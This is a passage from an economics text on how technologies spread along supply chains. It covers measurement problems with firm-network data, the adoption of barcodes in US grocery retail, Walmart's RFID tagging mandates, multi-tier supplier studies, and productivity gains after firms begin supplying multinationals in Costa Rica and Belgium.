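Value-added-tax and electronic invoice data give the most complete record of which firms trade with each other, because firms have to file them. They usually also show the value of trade, so researchers can tell a main supplier from a minor one. Many countries record only transactions or trade relationships above some minimum value. Ecuador and Hungary have no such threshold, and Bacilieri and colleagues found that their networks have remarkably similar quantitative properties, even though the economies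 differ. This suggests that when a network from another source looks very different, the way the data were recorded is a likelier explanation than the economy.

Tax records leave out foreign trading partners, so a Bavarian parts maker's Czech buyer is missing from the German records even if it was the firm that demanded the cameras. Pichler (2023) points out in *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* that national maps of supply networks are not connected to each other and that most researchers can't get access to them.

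### Missing links and affected comparison firms

When data omit some buyer-supplier links, the trading-partner effect usually looks smaller than it is. Suppose that having at least one adopting supplier raises a firm's chance of adopting from 20% to 30%. Each firm has ten suppliers, each of which adopts with probability 0.1, but the data include only three of the ten. Among the firms that appear unexposed, 52% have an adopter among their seven hidden suppliers, so the group's adoption rate is about 25%. The estimated effect is the gap between this rate and the 30% rate among firms with a visible adopter, which is about 5 points instead of 10.

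The error can also go the other way, as with the carmaker's hidden second supplier. If large firms have more complete records, recorded exposure partly measures firm size, and large firms adopt more. Missing links also make placebo tests unreliable, because some supposed non-partners are real partners, and their influence makes the trade link look irrelevant. The gaps also make a network look less connected than it is, which affects whole-network measures such as algebraic connectivity.

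Even with a complete map of trading links, the estimated effect can be wrong if the technology also affects the comparison firms. A firm with no adopting partner may have partners whose partners have adopted. If exposure raises adoption by 10 percentage points, and this more distant influence raises it by 3 points among the comparison firms, the estimate will be 7 points. Competition can make the estimate too high. If the comparison firms lose contracts to better-equipped rivals and put off their own investment, lowering their adoption by 3 points, the estimate will be 13 points.

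In studies of schools or villages, researchers sometimes avoid this problem by comparing whole groups that have no contact with each other. Production networks rarely split into such groups, so a study has to assume that influence stops at some point, commonly after one link. It's worth looking for evidence that supports this assumption.

### Questions to ask of a study

- What made the partner adopt, and could the same thing have reached the firm by another route?
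- What counts as adoption, and could the measure change without any real use of the technology?
- Which trade links are missing, and do large or advanced firms have fewer gaps?
- Did the researchers fix the links before the technology began to spread?
- Do similar firms without a trade link show the same effect?
- How much exposure would the firm have had by chance, given its number and kind of partners?
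- Could the comparison firms have gained or lost from the adoption too?

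## Barcodes in American retail

To use the Universal Product Code (UPC), the striped barcode on American groceries, manufacturers have to register for a number and print it on their packaging, and shops have to buy scanners that read it. Each investment depends on the other, because cashiers still have to key in the price if the product has no barcode or the shop has no scanner. This makes barcodes a natural test of the compatibility mechanism, although here the buyer and the supplier adopt two different tools that work together.

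Basker (2012), in *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, matched records of scanner installations to census data on American food shops for 1972, 1977 and 1982 to estimate how much a scanner's value depended on barcodes. On average, a scanner raised a shop's revenue per dollar of payroll by about 4.5%. The gain was larger for shops that earned more of their revenue from packaged groceries, because these generally carried barcodes earlier than fresh food. It was 1.4% for a shop that earned half its revenue from packaged groceries and 5.7% for one that earned 70%. At the average payroll of $816,000 a year, in 1982 dollars, those gains would save about $11,000 and $46,000 a year. A scanning system for a large shop cost about $300,000.

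### How the code began

In 1949 two graduate students, Bernard Silver and Joseph Woodland, filed for a patent on a machine-readable product symbol. Gerena (2014) writes in *Reading Between the Lines* that nobody wanted it because no machine could read the symbol reliably and firms had no common way of numbering products. By the late 1960s equipment makers were working on scanners, and grocers, whose after-tax profit was less than a cent per dollar of sales, were looking for ways to cut labour costs. But each chain still had its own product numbers. If each had also chosen its own symbol, a manufacturer would have needed separate stock for every chain.

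Manufacturers and retailers argued about a common code for years. Manufacturers wanted ten digits so they could keep their existing item numbers. Retailers wanted a shorter code that simpler and cheaper checkout systems could read, according to the BBC's *How the barcode changed retailing and manufacturing*. In August 1970 ten senior executives from both sides formed a committee and hired the consultancy McKinsey. They settled on ten digits, five for the manufacturer and five for the product. Before the announcement in May 1971, McKinsey's consultants collected written commitments from the industry's top executives. These pledges served the same purpose as the promise to adopt together in the earlier three-firm example. In 1973 the committee chose a striped symbol from IBM over a bull's-eye from RCA.

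A cashier at a Marsh supermarket in Troy, Ohio, scanned the first item on 26 June 1974. Staff had spent the previous night putting barcodes on hundreds of products, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The History of the Bar Code*. Pathmark, a chain preparing a scanning shop in New Jersey, found only 12 products with printed barcodes that June. Its staff had to produce and apply 250,000 labels a week, as a member of the project team recalls in Supermarket News. Industry leaders had talked Pathmark's reluctant chief executive into the project because they feared manufacturers would lose interest if no major chain installed scanners.

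### The slow start

McKinsey calculated that scanning would pay once manufacturers had put barcodes on at least 75% of their goods and at least 8,000 supermarkets, about a quarter of the total, had scanners. Manufacturers adopted barcodes much faster than shops adopted scanners. Basker and Simcoe (2020), in *Upstream, Downstream*, report that by mid-1975 half the items in a supermarket, by volume, had barcodes, but only thirty shops were scanning them. A year later, 4,412 manufacturers had registered for barcodes, but there were only 78 scanner installations.

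In the simplest compatibility model, these manufacturers should have waited. One reason they didn't is that registering was cheap, from a couple of hundred dollars to a little over $10,000 depending on revenue, although redesigning labels cost extra. They also feared that without a common standard, each large chain would impose its own symbol. Some were too optimistic about how soon shops would adopt scanning. An earlier version of the study, Basker and Simcoe (2017), reports that McKinsey had said manufacturers' spending would pay off if 5,000 shops were scanning by 1975, and that many people mistook this for a forecast.

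Food makers had another reason to adopt barcodes, unrelated to scanners. In 1973 the US Food and Drug Administration required more information on the labels of foods with added nutrients or nutritional claims. Many manufacturers had to redesign their packaging anyway, so adding a barcode cost little extra. The rule was a common shock, meaning that it affected many food manufacturers at once.

Shops had less reason to adopt scanners quickly. By 1976 six states required supermarkets with scanners to keep putting price stickers on individual items, which removed one of the main savings. Early results were also mixed. Of 50 retailers interviewed for a 1977 study that Basker cites, 23 reported faster checkouts, 12 reported no gain or a loss, and 15 couldn't tell. According to Brown's *A History of the Bar Code*, *Business Week* ran an article called "The Supermarket Scanner That Failed". Pathmark's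 profits passed their old level after one quarter, but the account in *Supermarket News* compares the benefits with the cost of labels and price files and doesn't mention the price of the equipment.

Basker concludes that low profitability held shops back more than the difficulty of coordinating with manufacturers did. The average saving was about $36,500 a year, so a $300,000 system would have taken eight years to pay for itself, and some shops upgraded theirs much sooner. But profitability depended on how many products had barcodes. If the relation Basker estimated held even for a shop that sold only packaged goods, that shop would have gained about 12%, or nearly $100,000 a year, and recovered the cost in about three years. This extrapolation is crude, because packaged goods are only a stand-in for goods with barcodes, but it suggests that the low profits largely resulted from the coordination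 problem.

Scanner installations sped up around 1981, and by the end of 1984 more than 10,000 supermarkets had scanners. By one account, more than 90% of grocery products had barcodes by 1980, well above McKinsey's threshold. Around the same time, manufacturers brought out scanners that could read small, wet or damaged barcodes. The national totals can't show whether the spread of barcodes or the better scanners did more to speed up installations.

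Outside groceries, large buyers drove the adoption of barcodes. Kmart required clothing suppliers to put a barcode on every item from 1983, and Walmart did so from 1987. Abernathy, Dunlop and colleagues (1995), in *The Information-Integrated Channel*, surveyed 118 business units of American clothing makers, which accounted for about 30% of the industry's domestic shipments. The average share of a unit's output with barcodes rose from 22% in 1988 to 60% in 1992, and the share of orders arriving electronically rose from 4.5% to 31.6%.

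### Registrations and shared shops

Basker and Simcoe (2021, *Journal of Political Economy*) ran the main statistical test of how barcodes spread between firms. They obtained close to 100,000 registrations up to 1992 from the Uniform Code Council, which issues barcode numbers, and matched the names and addresses to confidential US Census records. This let them follow about 779,300 manufacturers from 1975 to 1992.

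Basker and Simcoe matched about 70% of registrants with revenue of at least $2 million, but only about 40% of smaller ones. They count registered manufacturers they couldn't match as unregistered, which makes the comparison between registered and unregistered firms less reliable, especially among small firms. The files also don't show whether a registered firm ever printed a barcode, so registration is only a proxy for adoption.

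Ideally, Basker and Simcoe would have tested whether a manufacturer registers after its own buyers install scanners. But they had no record of who sold to whom, and no scanner data outside groceries. They instead measured how many *other* manufacturers selling through the same kinds of shop had registered, on the reasoning that these registrations reveal where scanners were in use. For industry $j$ in year $t$, this exposure is

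$$E_{jt} = \sum_r s_{jr} \sum_{m \neq j} u_{rm}\, R_{mt}.$$

Here $s_{jr}$ is the share of industry $j$'s retail sales that goes through shops of type $r$, and $u_{rm}$ is industry $m$'s share of what those shops sell, leaving out industry $j$'s own goods. $R_{mt}$ is the share of workers in industry $m$ whose firms have registered. Suppose shirt makers sell 90% of their shirts through department stores and 10% through grocers. If registration averages 30% among makers of the other goods sold in department stores and 60% among makers of the other goods sold by grocers, shirt makers' exposure is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33. The sales shares come from 1977, so later changes in where goods were sold can't affect them.

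A second measure counts registered firms in the manufacturer's own industry, and a third counts those in the same three-digit postcode area. The regressions estimate the chance that a firm not yet registered will register in a given year. They hold constant the firm's number of employees the year before, its age in each calendar year and whether it owns shops or wholesale businesses. The table shows how many percentage points that chance would rise if exposure went from zero to 100%. Basker and Simcoe repeated the analysis for 866,500 wholesalers.

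| Registered firms counted | Manufacturers | Manufacturers, with industry or area effects | Wholesalers | Wholesalers, with industry or area effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other industries, same kinds of shop | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 (could be zero) |
| Same industry | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Same postcode area | – | 0.0 | – | 0.5 |

These numbers are large because registration was rare. Only 0.34% of unregistered manufacturers registered in an average year. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure through shared shops, about 12 percentage points, is associated with a rise in that rate to 0.67%, or to about 0.58% after controlling for lasting differences between industries.

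### What else could explain the pattern

The controls address several alternative explanations. Holding employment constant removes much of the effect of firm size, and the age-by-year effects remove national changes such as cheaper printing. Industry effects account for barcodes suiting some industries' products better than others. The 2017 version measured manufacturers' exposure only within their own industry, where firms also share costs, trade associations and regulations. The later measure excludes the firm's own industry and still gives a clear result, which makes the case considerably stronger.

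The postcode result counts against imitation between neighbouring manufacturers, but Basker and Simcoe use it to argue more broadly that manufacturers weren't just imitating each other. A soup maker in Ohio could still follow one in California through the trade press, and McKinsey's consultants had presented the committee's plan to dozens of groups of manufacturers and retailers. Basker and Simcoe acknowledge that they can't separate imitation from their preferred explanation if imitation happens mainly within industries or supply chains. The result also doesn't hold for wholesalers, among whom the postcode measure does predict registration.

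Changes that reach one retail channel at a particular time are a bigger worry. The 1973 food-labelling rule, for example, affected many products in the same shops. Some of the registrations it prompted probably fell before the data begin, but firms may have spread their redesigns over several years. The regressions can't remove such a shock by including a separate effect for each industry and year, because all firms in an industry have the same shared-shop exposure in a given year, and those effects would absorb it completely. Because those firms share the same exposure, the five million yearly observations also contain far less evidence than five million independent ones would. Basker and Simcoe's margins of error allow for links between firms in the same industry, but not for shocks that hit different industries selling through the same shops.

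Basker and Simcoe's measure also doesn't identify actual trading partners. Kmart's shirt supplier has the same exposure as a shirt maker that sells only to small shops without scanners. The exposure comes from other suppliers, such as a toaster maker that also sells to Kmart, rather than from Kmart itself. They therefore interpret their estimate as a correlated effect in Manski's sense, meaning that the shirt maker and the toaster maker both register because they face the same shops with scanners. On this reading, the shops' scanners can influence each supplier, but the toaster maker's registration has no direct effect on the shirt maker's.

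For a full two-way network effect, barcodes must also have persuaded shops to buy scanners. The manufacturer results would look much the same if shops had bought scanners purely because the machines improved, so Basker and Simcoe tested this separately on about 89,500 food shops between 1974 and 1984. They used each shop's mix of products to estimate how many of its goods came from registered manufacturers. A shop one standard deviation higher on this measure was 23% more likely to install a scanner in a given year. Among the 3,300 shops in the data that installed one by 1984, the figure was only about 3%. The measure helps to predict which shops bought scanners but is little help in predicting when, so it is weak evidence that shops were waiting for barcodes.

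### What happened after firms registered

Basker and Simcoe then compared each registrant with a manufacturer that had not registered by 1992 but was similar in age, size and recent growth. They drew these matches from all manufacturing industries, because a competitor in the same industry might lose orders to the registrant, which would make the registrant's growth look better than it was. After registration, registrants' employment rose by about 13% and their revenue by about 10% relative to the matched firms.

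Employment jumped by about 10% in the year a firm registered and by another 10% over the next two years. To check whether any fast-growing firm would show the same pattern, Basker and Simcoe assigned the registrants' dates to unregistered firms in the same broad industries with similar earlier growth. These firms showed no such jump.

A barcode alone is unlikely to make a factory 10% bigger within a year. Suppose Kmart offers a shirt maker a large contract on condition that every shirt has a barcode. The contract leads the shirt maker to register for barcodes and hire more workers in the same year. Basker and Simcoe consider it just as likely that new demand led firms to register as that registering brought in the orders. If the demand came first, the technology spread when a firm gained a new buyer rather than through an existing trade link. Data that don't name the buyers can't show whether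 the technology spread through new buyers or existing ones.

Barcode registration was also associated with more new products. The chance that a manufacturer applied for a trademark in a given year rose by 4.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.6% across all manufacturers, and the gap between registrants and their matched firms reached 13 points after ten years. Cheaper stock tracking gave shops a reason to carry more varieties and manufacturers a reason to supply them.

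Across 422 manufacturing industries, a one-standard-deviation rise in barcode registration was associated with 6% to 7% more imports. Basker and Simcoe treat registration as a sign that retailers had automated and could manage more suppliers, because a barcode on an American manufacturer's product doesn't itself bring in foreign goods. They accept that growing imports may have encouraged retailers to automate.

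### Compatibility, pressure or learning

Learning from other manufacturers is a poor explanation for the shared-shop result. A shirt maker has little to learn from a toaster maker about labels, yet both gain from barcodes when the same shop scans them. Manufacturers did need some know-how, and many feared that their printed symbols wouldn't scan. Gerena reports that they tested marked goods at IBM's site in Raleigh, so at least some of the know-how came from an equipment maker rather than a trading partner.

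Buyer pressure explains the data about as well as compatibility does, since both predict that suppliers register when their buyers scan. Abernathy and colleagues heard in a wide range of interviews that suppliers adopted barcodes and electronic ordering because of pressure from retailers. Adoption was a real partnership in only a few cases, typically involving large suppliers with well-known brands. Some retailers fined suppliers for inaccurate shipments or returned late orders. Yet 44% of the orders retailers transmitted in 1992 came without sales data or forecasts. Basker and Simcoe also found no rise in manufacturers' productivity after registration. Most likely, compatibility made barcodes valuable to retailers, who then used their orders to make suppliers adopt them.

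Learning is more plausible among the shops. Executives from around the world visited Pathmark's scanning shop, and the former team member believes seeing it run smoothly gave other retailers the confidence to start their own trials. Basker and Simcoe (2017) cite several studies in which supermarkets were more likely to install scanners if others in their metropolitan area already had them. Those supermarkets were competitors, not trading partners, and they may have been learning from each other or trying not to lose customers to a faster checkout.

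## Walmart's requirement that suppliers use radio tags

Basker and Simcoe could not tell whether new orders led manufacturers to register for barcodes or the other way round. Walmart's next labelling requirement, for radio tags, is easier to date because the company announced it publicly, with a deadline, and the tags had only niche uses before then.

A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag is a chip with an antenna that stores a number. The tags Walmart required were passive, meaning they had no battery. A reader's radio waves power any tag within range, which then sends back its number. A cashier has to point a barcode scanner at each label, but an RFID reader can pick up hundreds of tags a second, including tags it has no clear view of. The number also identifies an individual case of goods, not just the type of product. In one record from 2006, a case reached a Walmart distribution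 centre on 4 August and a store on 9 August. Staff took it to the sales floor two days later, and the empty box reached the crusher 48 minutes after that.

### The order and the response

In June 2003 Linda Dillman, Walmart's chief information officer, said the company would ask its top 100 suppliers to put radio tags on pallets and cases by 1 January 2005. According to RFID Journal's *Wal-Mart Draws Line in the Sand* (2003), Dillman expected tagging to eventually become a requirement, as electronic ordering had. RFID Journal's *Wal-Mart Expands RFID Mandate* reports that Walmart later extended the demand to all suppliers, who had until the end of 2006 to comply.

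Suppliers had to pay all their own costs, including the tags. *Wal-Mart sells its suppliers on RFID* (MHL News) cites an analysts' estimate that put the cost to makers of consumer goods at about $2 billion. *Meeting Wal-Mart's RFID Mandate* (RFID Journal, 2003) reports that at a trade meeting that October, a Pfizer logistics manager called the announcement a wake-up call.

Walmart softened the requirement as the deadline approached. Schuman (2004), in *Wal-Mart Gives Suppliers RFID Holiday Gift*, reports that Walmart let the start slip to February, partly because some suppliers had ordered their tags too late. By then, 37 other suppliers had volunteered to take part alongside the top 100. The requirement covered only goods bound for three distribution centres in Texas, and Food Engineering's *Wal-Mart shows flexibility with RFID mandate* describes a wide range of negotiated deals even for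 those.

The best evidence on how suppliers complied is a survey by Stephen Banker, an analyst at the consultancy ARC. About 40% of the top 100 suppliers had spent between $1 million and $2 million to get ready, according to eWeek's *Grasping Product Movement, Tighter Collaboration with RFID*. The same article reports that Bayer had put its RFID plans on hold before Walmart's announcement, so the requirement plausibly caused its spending. Gillette was an early leader in the technology and would probably have adopted some of it anyway.

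### Fewer empty shelves

Walmart commissioned the University of Arkansas to find out whether the tags kept shelves fuller. Hardgrave, Waller and Miller (2005), in *Does RFID Reduce Out of Stocks?*, picked 12 test stores at random from the 104 that had RFID readers, and 12 control stores without readers that were similar in location, size and sales. For 29 weeks, from February to September 2005, a contractor scanned every empty shelf space in all 24 stores every day.

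The tags helped by automating one task, listing the products to fetch from the stockroom. Normally, staff made this list by looking for gaps on the shelves. In the test stores, readers at the stockroom doors recorded which cases had come in and which had gone out to the shop floor. Software compared these records with sales at the tills to make the list. The software was off for the first eight weeks. It then listed up to ten products per department per day, and from late June it had no limit.

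The table gives the average weekly number of empty spaces among the 4,554 products that had tags when the study began.

| Period | Test stores | Control stores |
|---|---|---|
| Software off | 474 | 408 |
| Up to ten products per department | 399 | 406 |
| No limit | 352 | 387 |
| Change from first period to last | −26% | −5% |

The study's headline figure of 21% is the 26% minus the 5%. The researchers first announced a figure of 16%, which Progressive Grocer reported in *University of Arkansas Study Quantifies Wal-Mart's RFID-Initiated Improvements*. The later 21% figure compares only matched stores.

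The test stores started with more empty spaces than the control stores, so part of their improvement may have been a return to normal. But Hardgrave and colleagues also compared tagged products with untagged ones from the same departments of the same stores. Empty spaces fell by 5.1 a week for the tagged products and 1.2 for the untagged ones, close to the 1.1 in the control stores. A better store manager would have reduced empty spaces for both tagged and untagged products. The comparison also suggests that staff didn't keep the tagged products stocked by neglecting the others.

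The size of the effect is less certain. Five of the twelve test stores stopped receiving tagged goods when Walmart reorganised its distribution, so the main results come from the other seven. The paper gives no margins of error. In a follow-up, *RFID's Impact on Out of Stocks* (2006), the researchers acknowledged that using control stores was the only way they had accounted for other influences on empty shelves.

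Suppliers also gain from full shelves, but a rough calculation shows why many were unenthusiastic about the tags. Hardgrave and colleagues cite an estimate that suppliers lose about 2.6% of their sales to empty shelves, or $26 million for a supplier with $1 billion in sales. If tags cut that loss by 21% everywhere, the supplier would sell about $5.5 million more. But only 104 stores had readers in early 2005. Even if the supplier sold only to Walmart, and spread its sales evenly over the 3,000 stores that were due to get readers, it would gain about $190,000 a year in sales, and much less in profit. The outlay for many large suppliers was over $1 million.

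### Tagging without using the tags

A supplier that has to tag its cases for Walmart has good reason to do as little as possible. It can run its factory and warehouse as before, pick out the cases bound for Texas just before loading, and stick a tag on each. People in the trade called this "slap and ship". Another supplier might tag every case on the production line, read the tags at its own doors, and use the data to find stock and check orders. Both suppliers' cases scan the same way at Walmart, but only the second supplier has adopted RFID in the sense of using it in its own operations.

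Slap and ship was probably common. Hardgrave and colleagues note that RFID tracking at the time began when goods left the supplier's premises. A dataset that counted every supplier shipping tagged cases would therefore record 137 adoptions around February 2005, and a regression on those data would find a very large effect of Walmart's adoption on its suppliers. The effect on shipments would be real, but the data would greatly overstate how many suppliers had learned to use the technology. Spending figures don't solve this problem, because a supplier could have spent $1 million on tags and printers or on rebuilding its warehouse system.

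Hardgrave and colleagues cite a survey of 510 companies in which the most common reason for planning to use RFID was to improve processes, not to meet a buyer's demand. But the survey asked about plans rather than actual use, and managers may prefer to present a purchase as their own idea.

Comparing the suppliers ranked just above Walmart's 100-supplier cut-off with those just below it would not reliably measure Walmart's influence, because the volunteers came from below the cut-off and the other firms there knew that their own deadline was coming. Target, Albertsons, Best Buy and the US Department of Defense also issued RFID requirements soon after Walmart, so a supplier that tagged its goods may have been responding to several buyers at once.

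### From cases to single items

Walmart missed its 2006 goal, and the programme stalled, most likely because the costs and gains fell to different companies. Packaging World's *Pilot from Walmart, Hanes/Gildan Teaches Cartons to Talk via RFID, 2D* (2026) quotes Jonathan Gregory of GS1 US, the successor to the Uniform Code Council, who says that tagging often creates value in the retailer's stores while the brand owner bears much of the cost.

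When Walmart tried again, it asked for tags on individual items. Lowry Solutions' *The Walmart RFID Mandate* dates the requirement to 2020 for clothing, jewellery and tyres, and to September 2022 for toys, home goods, electronics and sporting goods. Online shopping had given Walmart a stronger reason for tagging, because a shop that promises a customer a particular shirt for collection has to know that the shirt is there. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Walmart expands RFID tag system* quotes a retail specialist who thinks e-commerce can't succeed without up-to-date stock figures.

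Walmart's October 2024 rules for general merchandise cover 19 departments, from kitchenware to car batteries, with no minimum price (Walmart, 2024). Suppliers had to switch to a newer type of tag by August 2025. A draft from October 2024 would add beauty, pet, baby and personal-care products and non-prescription medicines (Walmart, 2024). It makes suppliers pay all costs of tag errors in stores and requires them to have samples approved by a laboratory at Auburn University before they ship anything. The draft encourages suppliers to look for uses of RFID in their own operations, but doesn't require them to find any. A supplier can buy labels with the technology already in them by having the company that prints its packaging embed and encode the tags.

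By 2026, Walmart's clothing business was "100% saturated" with item tags, according to Randall Anzalone, who is responsible for the company's inventory accuracy. But Justin Patton, who runs the Auburn laboratory, said at the same conference that most tags are attached at the factory and that hardly anyone reads them again until just before the customer takes the product home. More than twenty years after the first announcement, you would still learn very little about suppliers' use of RFID by counting tagged products.

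The underwear maker Hanesbrands, now part of Gildan, is an exception. From February to April 2026 it shipped about 30,000 cartons to Walmart in a pilot that tracked each one from packing to store. Its distribution centre already had RFID readers, but its carton labels had no chips until the pilot. Hanesbrands wanted evidence for disputes in which Walmart says a delivery was short. Dan Hardy, its director of customer operations, called the problem a "multimillion-dollar issue". The readers detected nearly all the cartons, but the published results don't include how much money Hanesbrands recovered. Patton joked that conference organisers "call Dan" when they want a supplier to talk about RFID, though they have several retailers to choose from.

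Walmart is also rolling out tags without depending on suppliers to use them. Inklebarger (2026), in *Walmart to deploy 90 million Wiliot IoT tags by end of 2026*, describes battery-free Bluetooth stickers that monitor the temperature of perishable food in transit. The number of stickers measures Walmart's adoption, even when they travel on a supplier's goods.

### Beyond the first tier

Walmart could check cases for tags when they arrived. A buyer has much less control over its suppliers' suppliers, with whom it usually has no contract. If it wants them to adopt a technology, it generally has to rely on its direct, or first-tier, suppliers to pass the demand on.

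Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion through supply chain orchestration*, studied a buyer that relied more on helping its partners than on giving them orders. "Drive X", their name for a Chinese-German carmaker, works with six partners on self-driving systems and in-car software. In 35 interviews between May and November 2024, its staff and partners described training workshops, shared test facilities and joint software development. Drive X also sent engineers to a partner that makes electronic controllers, to make the controllers faster and more stable. This resembles Toyota's help for its suppliers and is a fairly detailed example of information transfer.

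The study by Shen and colleagues is weaker evidence that Drive X spread digital technology to its suppliers. The partners include a leading maker of lidar (laser sensors for self-driving cars) and three providers of cloud or internet services, which were unlikely to need a carmaker to introduce them to digital technology. One of them developed the large AI model that Drive X installs in its cars, so in that case the technology moved from supplier to buyer. Much of what Shen and colleagues call diffusion is joint product development. They also chose the six partners for their close work with Drive X, which leaves out any supplier that refused or dropped out.

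Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) included second-tier suppliers directly in *Diffusion of digital transformation initiatives in multi-tier supply chains*. They studied five supply chains, each made up of a large Western buyer, its first-tier supplier in Asia and one of that firm's own suppliers, and interviewed two people at each of the 15 firms in 2023. The buyers wanted different things, from 3D design tools to digital supplier audits that used RFID.

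Only two of the five first-tier suppliers, those in India and Indonesia, shared information fully with the second tier and developed solutions with it. The other three held information back. Two of them, in Vietnam and Thailand, made cosmetic changes to pass the buyer's audits and then returned to their earlier practices. The supplier in Bangladesh said it held frequent training sessions for its own supplier, but the researchers found no documents to support this, and the second-tier firm described the training as sporadic and inadequate.

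Interviews are good at uncovering this kind of behaviour. An adoption register would have listed the Vietnamese and Thai firms as successes, and a survey of first-tier suppliers alone would have recorded the Bangladeshi firm's account of its training with nothing to contradict it. Interviewing both sides of a trade link exposes such disagreements and lets people explain their reasons. The Vietnamese supplier, for instance, pointed to the cost of certificates and new systems. Its complaint fits an earlier study of environmental and social rules, *Sustainability in multi-tier supply chains*, which concluded from three cases that buyers should reward a first-tier supplier separately for complying itself and for getting its own suppliers to comply.

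Zhang and colleagues also argue that technology reaches second-tier suppliers best when the buyer and the first-tier supplier trust each other and share the same goals. Their evidence can't establish this, because the five chains differ in country, industry and technology as well as in trust, and a successful project may itself create trust. Much of the evidence on both the relationship and the outcome comes from the same interviews, and a manager who is pleased with a partner is likely to speak well of both. We also can't tell from interviews what the second-tier firms would have adopted if the buyer had asked for nothing.

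The five cases in Zhang and colleagues' study also can't show how often a requirement gets past the first tier. The study covered only chains in which the first-tier supplier was already responsible for developing and monitoring its own suppliers' digital skills. The buyer helped choose the first-tier supplier, which then led the researchers to the second-tier supplier. Firms are unlikely to recommend their worst relationships, so the usual record may well be worse than three disappointing cases out of five.

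## Becoming a supplier to a multinational in Costa Rica and Belgium

Tagged cases showed which suppliers had obeyed Walmart, but not whether any of them worked better as a result. Economists studying Costa Rica and Belgium could measure how much small firms improved after they began selling to an advanced buyer, typically a multinational, but had no record of which technologies the firms adopted.

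A supplier's first sale to a multinational has a date, so researchers can use an event study to test whether know-how passes from buyer to supplier. If it does, the supplier should start to improve after the sale and not before. The sale also creates a new trade link, whereas most links in other studies already existed when the technology arrived.

Most earlier researchers couldn't see which firms sold to which multinationals. They asked instead whether firms did better when multinationals had invested heavily in the industries those firms usually sold to, and their results ranged from strongly positive to negative. One likely reason is that this industry measure is a poor guide to who actually supplies multinationals. *The Effects of Joining Multinational Supply Chains* (Alfaro-Ureña, Manelici and Vasquez, 2021) compared the measure with Costa Rican tax records and found that it predicted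 less than 1% of the actual links between domestic firms and multinationals.

### Productivity as indirect evidence

Both studies measure total factor productivity, which is the part of a firm's output that its inputs don't account for. In a common form,

$$\ln A = \ln R - a\ln L - b\ln K - c\ln M,$$

where $A$ is productivity, $R$ is sales, and $L$, $K$ and $M$ are workers, capital and materials. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ reflect how strongly each input raises sales. If a parts maker's sales rise by 5% while its inputs stay the same, its measured productivity rises by about 5%.

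That rise in productivity could come from a new inspection system, a better plant manager, staff working harder because the plant has plenty of orders, or a higher price for the same parts. Productivity is therefore only indirect evidence of technology transfer, and its strength depends on how well a study rules out the other explanations.

### Growth after the first sale

Costa Rican firms must report every buyer and supplier with whom they did about $4,200 or more of business in a year. Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues used these reports for 2008 to 2017, together with company tax returns and social security records. They found 3,697 domestic firms that first sold to a large multinational's local affiliate between 2010 and 2015. These firms had 17 workers on average, and the multinationals had 481. In the first year, sales to the multinational averaged $62,400, or 19% of the supplier's total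 sales.

Four years later, the suppliers' sales were 33% higher than in the year before the first sale, relative to other firms in the same industry and province. They had 26% more workers, and their productivity was 4% to 9% higher, depending on how the researchers estimated it. (These percentages are changes in logarithms. They are accurate for small changes, but the 33% is really about 40%.)

Part of the growth came from other buyers. In the year of the first sale to the multinational, sales to everyone else fell by 19%, probably because the suppliers couldn't expand fast enough to serve both. Four years later, those sales were 20% above their starting level, mostly because the suppliers had found new buyers.

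Amiti, Duprez and colleagues (2024), in *FDI and superstar spillovers*, ran a similar study on Belgian value-added-tax records for 2002 to 2014, which cover all sales between firms of at least €250 a year. They looked at three overlapping kinds of "superstar" buyer:

- multinationals, meaning firms with at least 10% foreign ownership or a stake of at least 10% in a firm abroad
- firms outside wholesaling that export at least 10% of their sales
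- the largest 0.1% of firms by sales

A supplier counts as treated when it first sells to a superstar firm and the sale makes up at least 10% of its revenue that year. Its productivity then rises by 7% to 9% over four years, whichever kind of superstar firm it supplies.

The table shows by what percentage suppliers' productivity in each country differed from its level in the year before their first sale to a multinational. Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues used four standard measures of productivity and a fifth that explicitly allows for learning from multinational buyers.

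| | Costa Rica, four standard measures | Costa Rica, fifth measure | Belgium, multinational buyer | Belgium, very large buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years before | 1.5 to 2.0 | −2.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Year of first sale | 4.4 to 6.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| One year after | 5.7 to 8.2 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Four years after | 6.4 to 8.6 | 4.2 | 8.9 | 7.7 |

### Were the suppliers already improving?

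Large buyers choose better suppliers. Before their first sale to one of Belgium's largest firms, suppliers had average sales of €1.9 million, compared with €1.1 million for the comparison firms, and their productivity was 6.3% higher. Firm fixed effects remove these lasting differences, but buyers may also choose firms that are about to improve, which fixed effects don't account for.

Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues conclude that the Costa Rican suppliers' productivity was not growing before their first sale to a multinational. The four standard measures support this, but on the fifth, productivity rose by about 0.9 percentage points a year in the three years before the sale and about 0.8 points a year afterwards, so the contract made no visible difference to the pace of improvement on that measure. The early figures are imprecise, but the 4% at the bottom of the study's 4% to 9% range comes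 from this fifth measure, so it isn't a safe lower bound.

The Belgian results also call for caution. When Amiti and colleagues dropped the 10% rule and counted every first sale to a superstar, however small, suppliers' productivity was already rising before the sale, though by much less than it rose afterwards. Requiring a substantial sale makes sense, because a supplier has little reason to change its methods for a trivial order. But the early rise shows that improving firms attract large buyers.

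A flat trend before the first sale can't rule out the possibility that a new manager won the contract and reorganised the factory in the same year. To check for this, Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues dropped suppliers that had hired a new manager in the year of the first sale or the year before. In separate tests, they dropped suppliers that had hired someone from a multinational or from one of its suppliers. The results held each time, so know-how brought in by such recruits just before the contract can't explain the gains either.

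They also compared firms that had competed for the same contract. Costa Rica's trade promotion agency, Procomer, scores domestic firms on their readiness to supply multinationals, using details that tax records lack, such as whether anyone at the firm speaks English. When a multinational needs an input, Procomer sends it a shortlist of the highest-scoring firms. The winners' sales and productivity grew relative to the losers', much as in the main results. This is the most convincing comparison in the study, but it covers only 31 contracts, and the multinational may have chosen the winner for strengths that the score doesn't measure.

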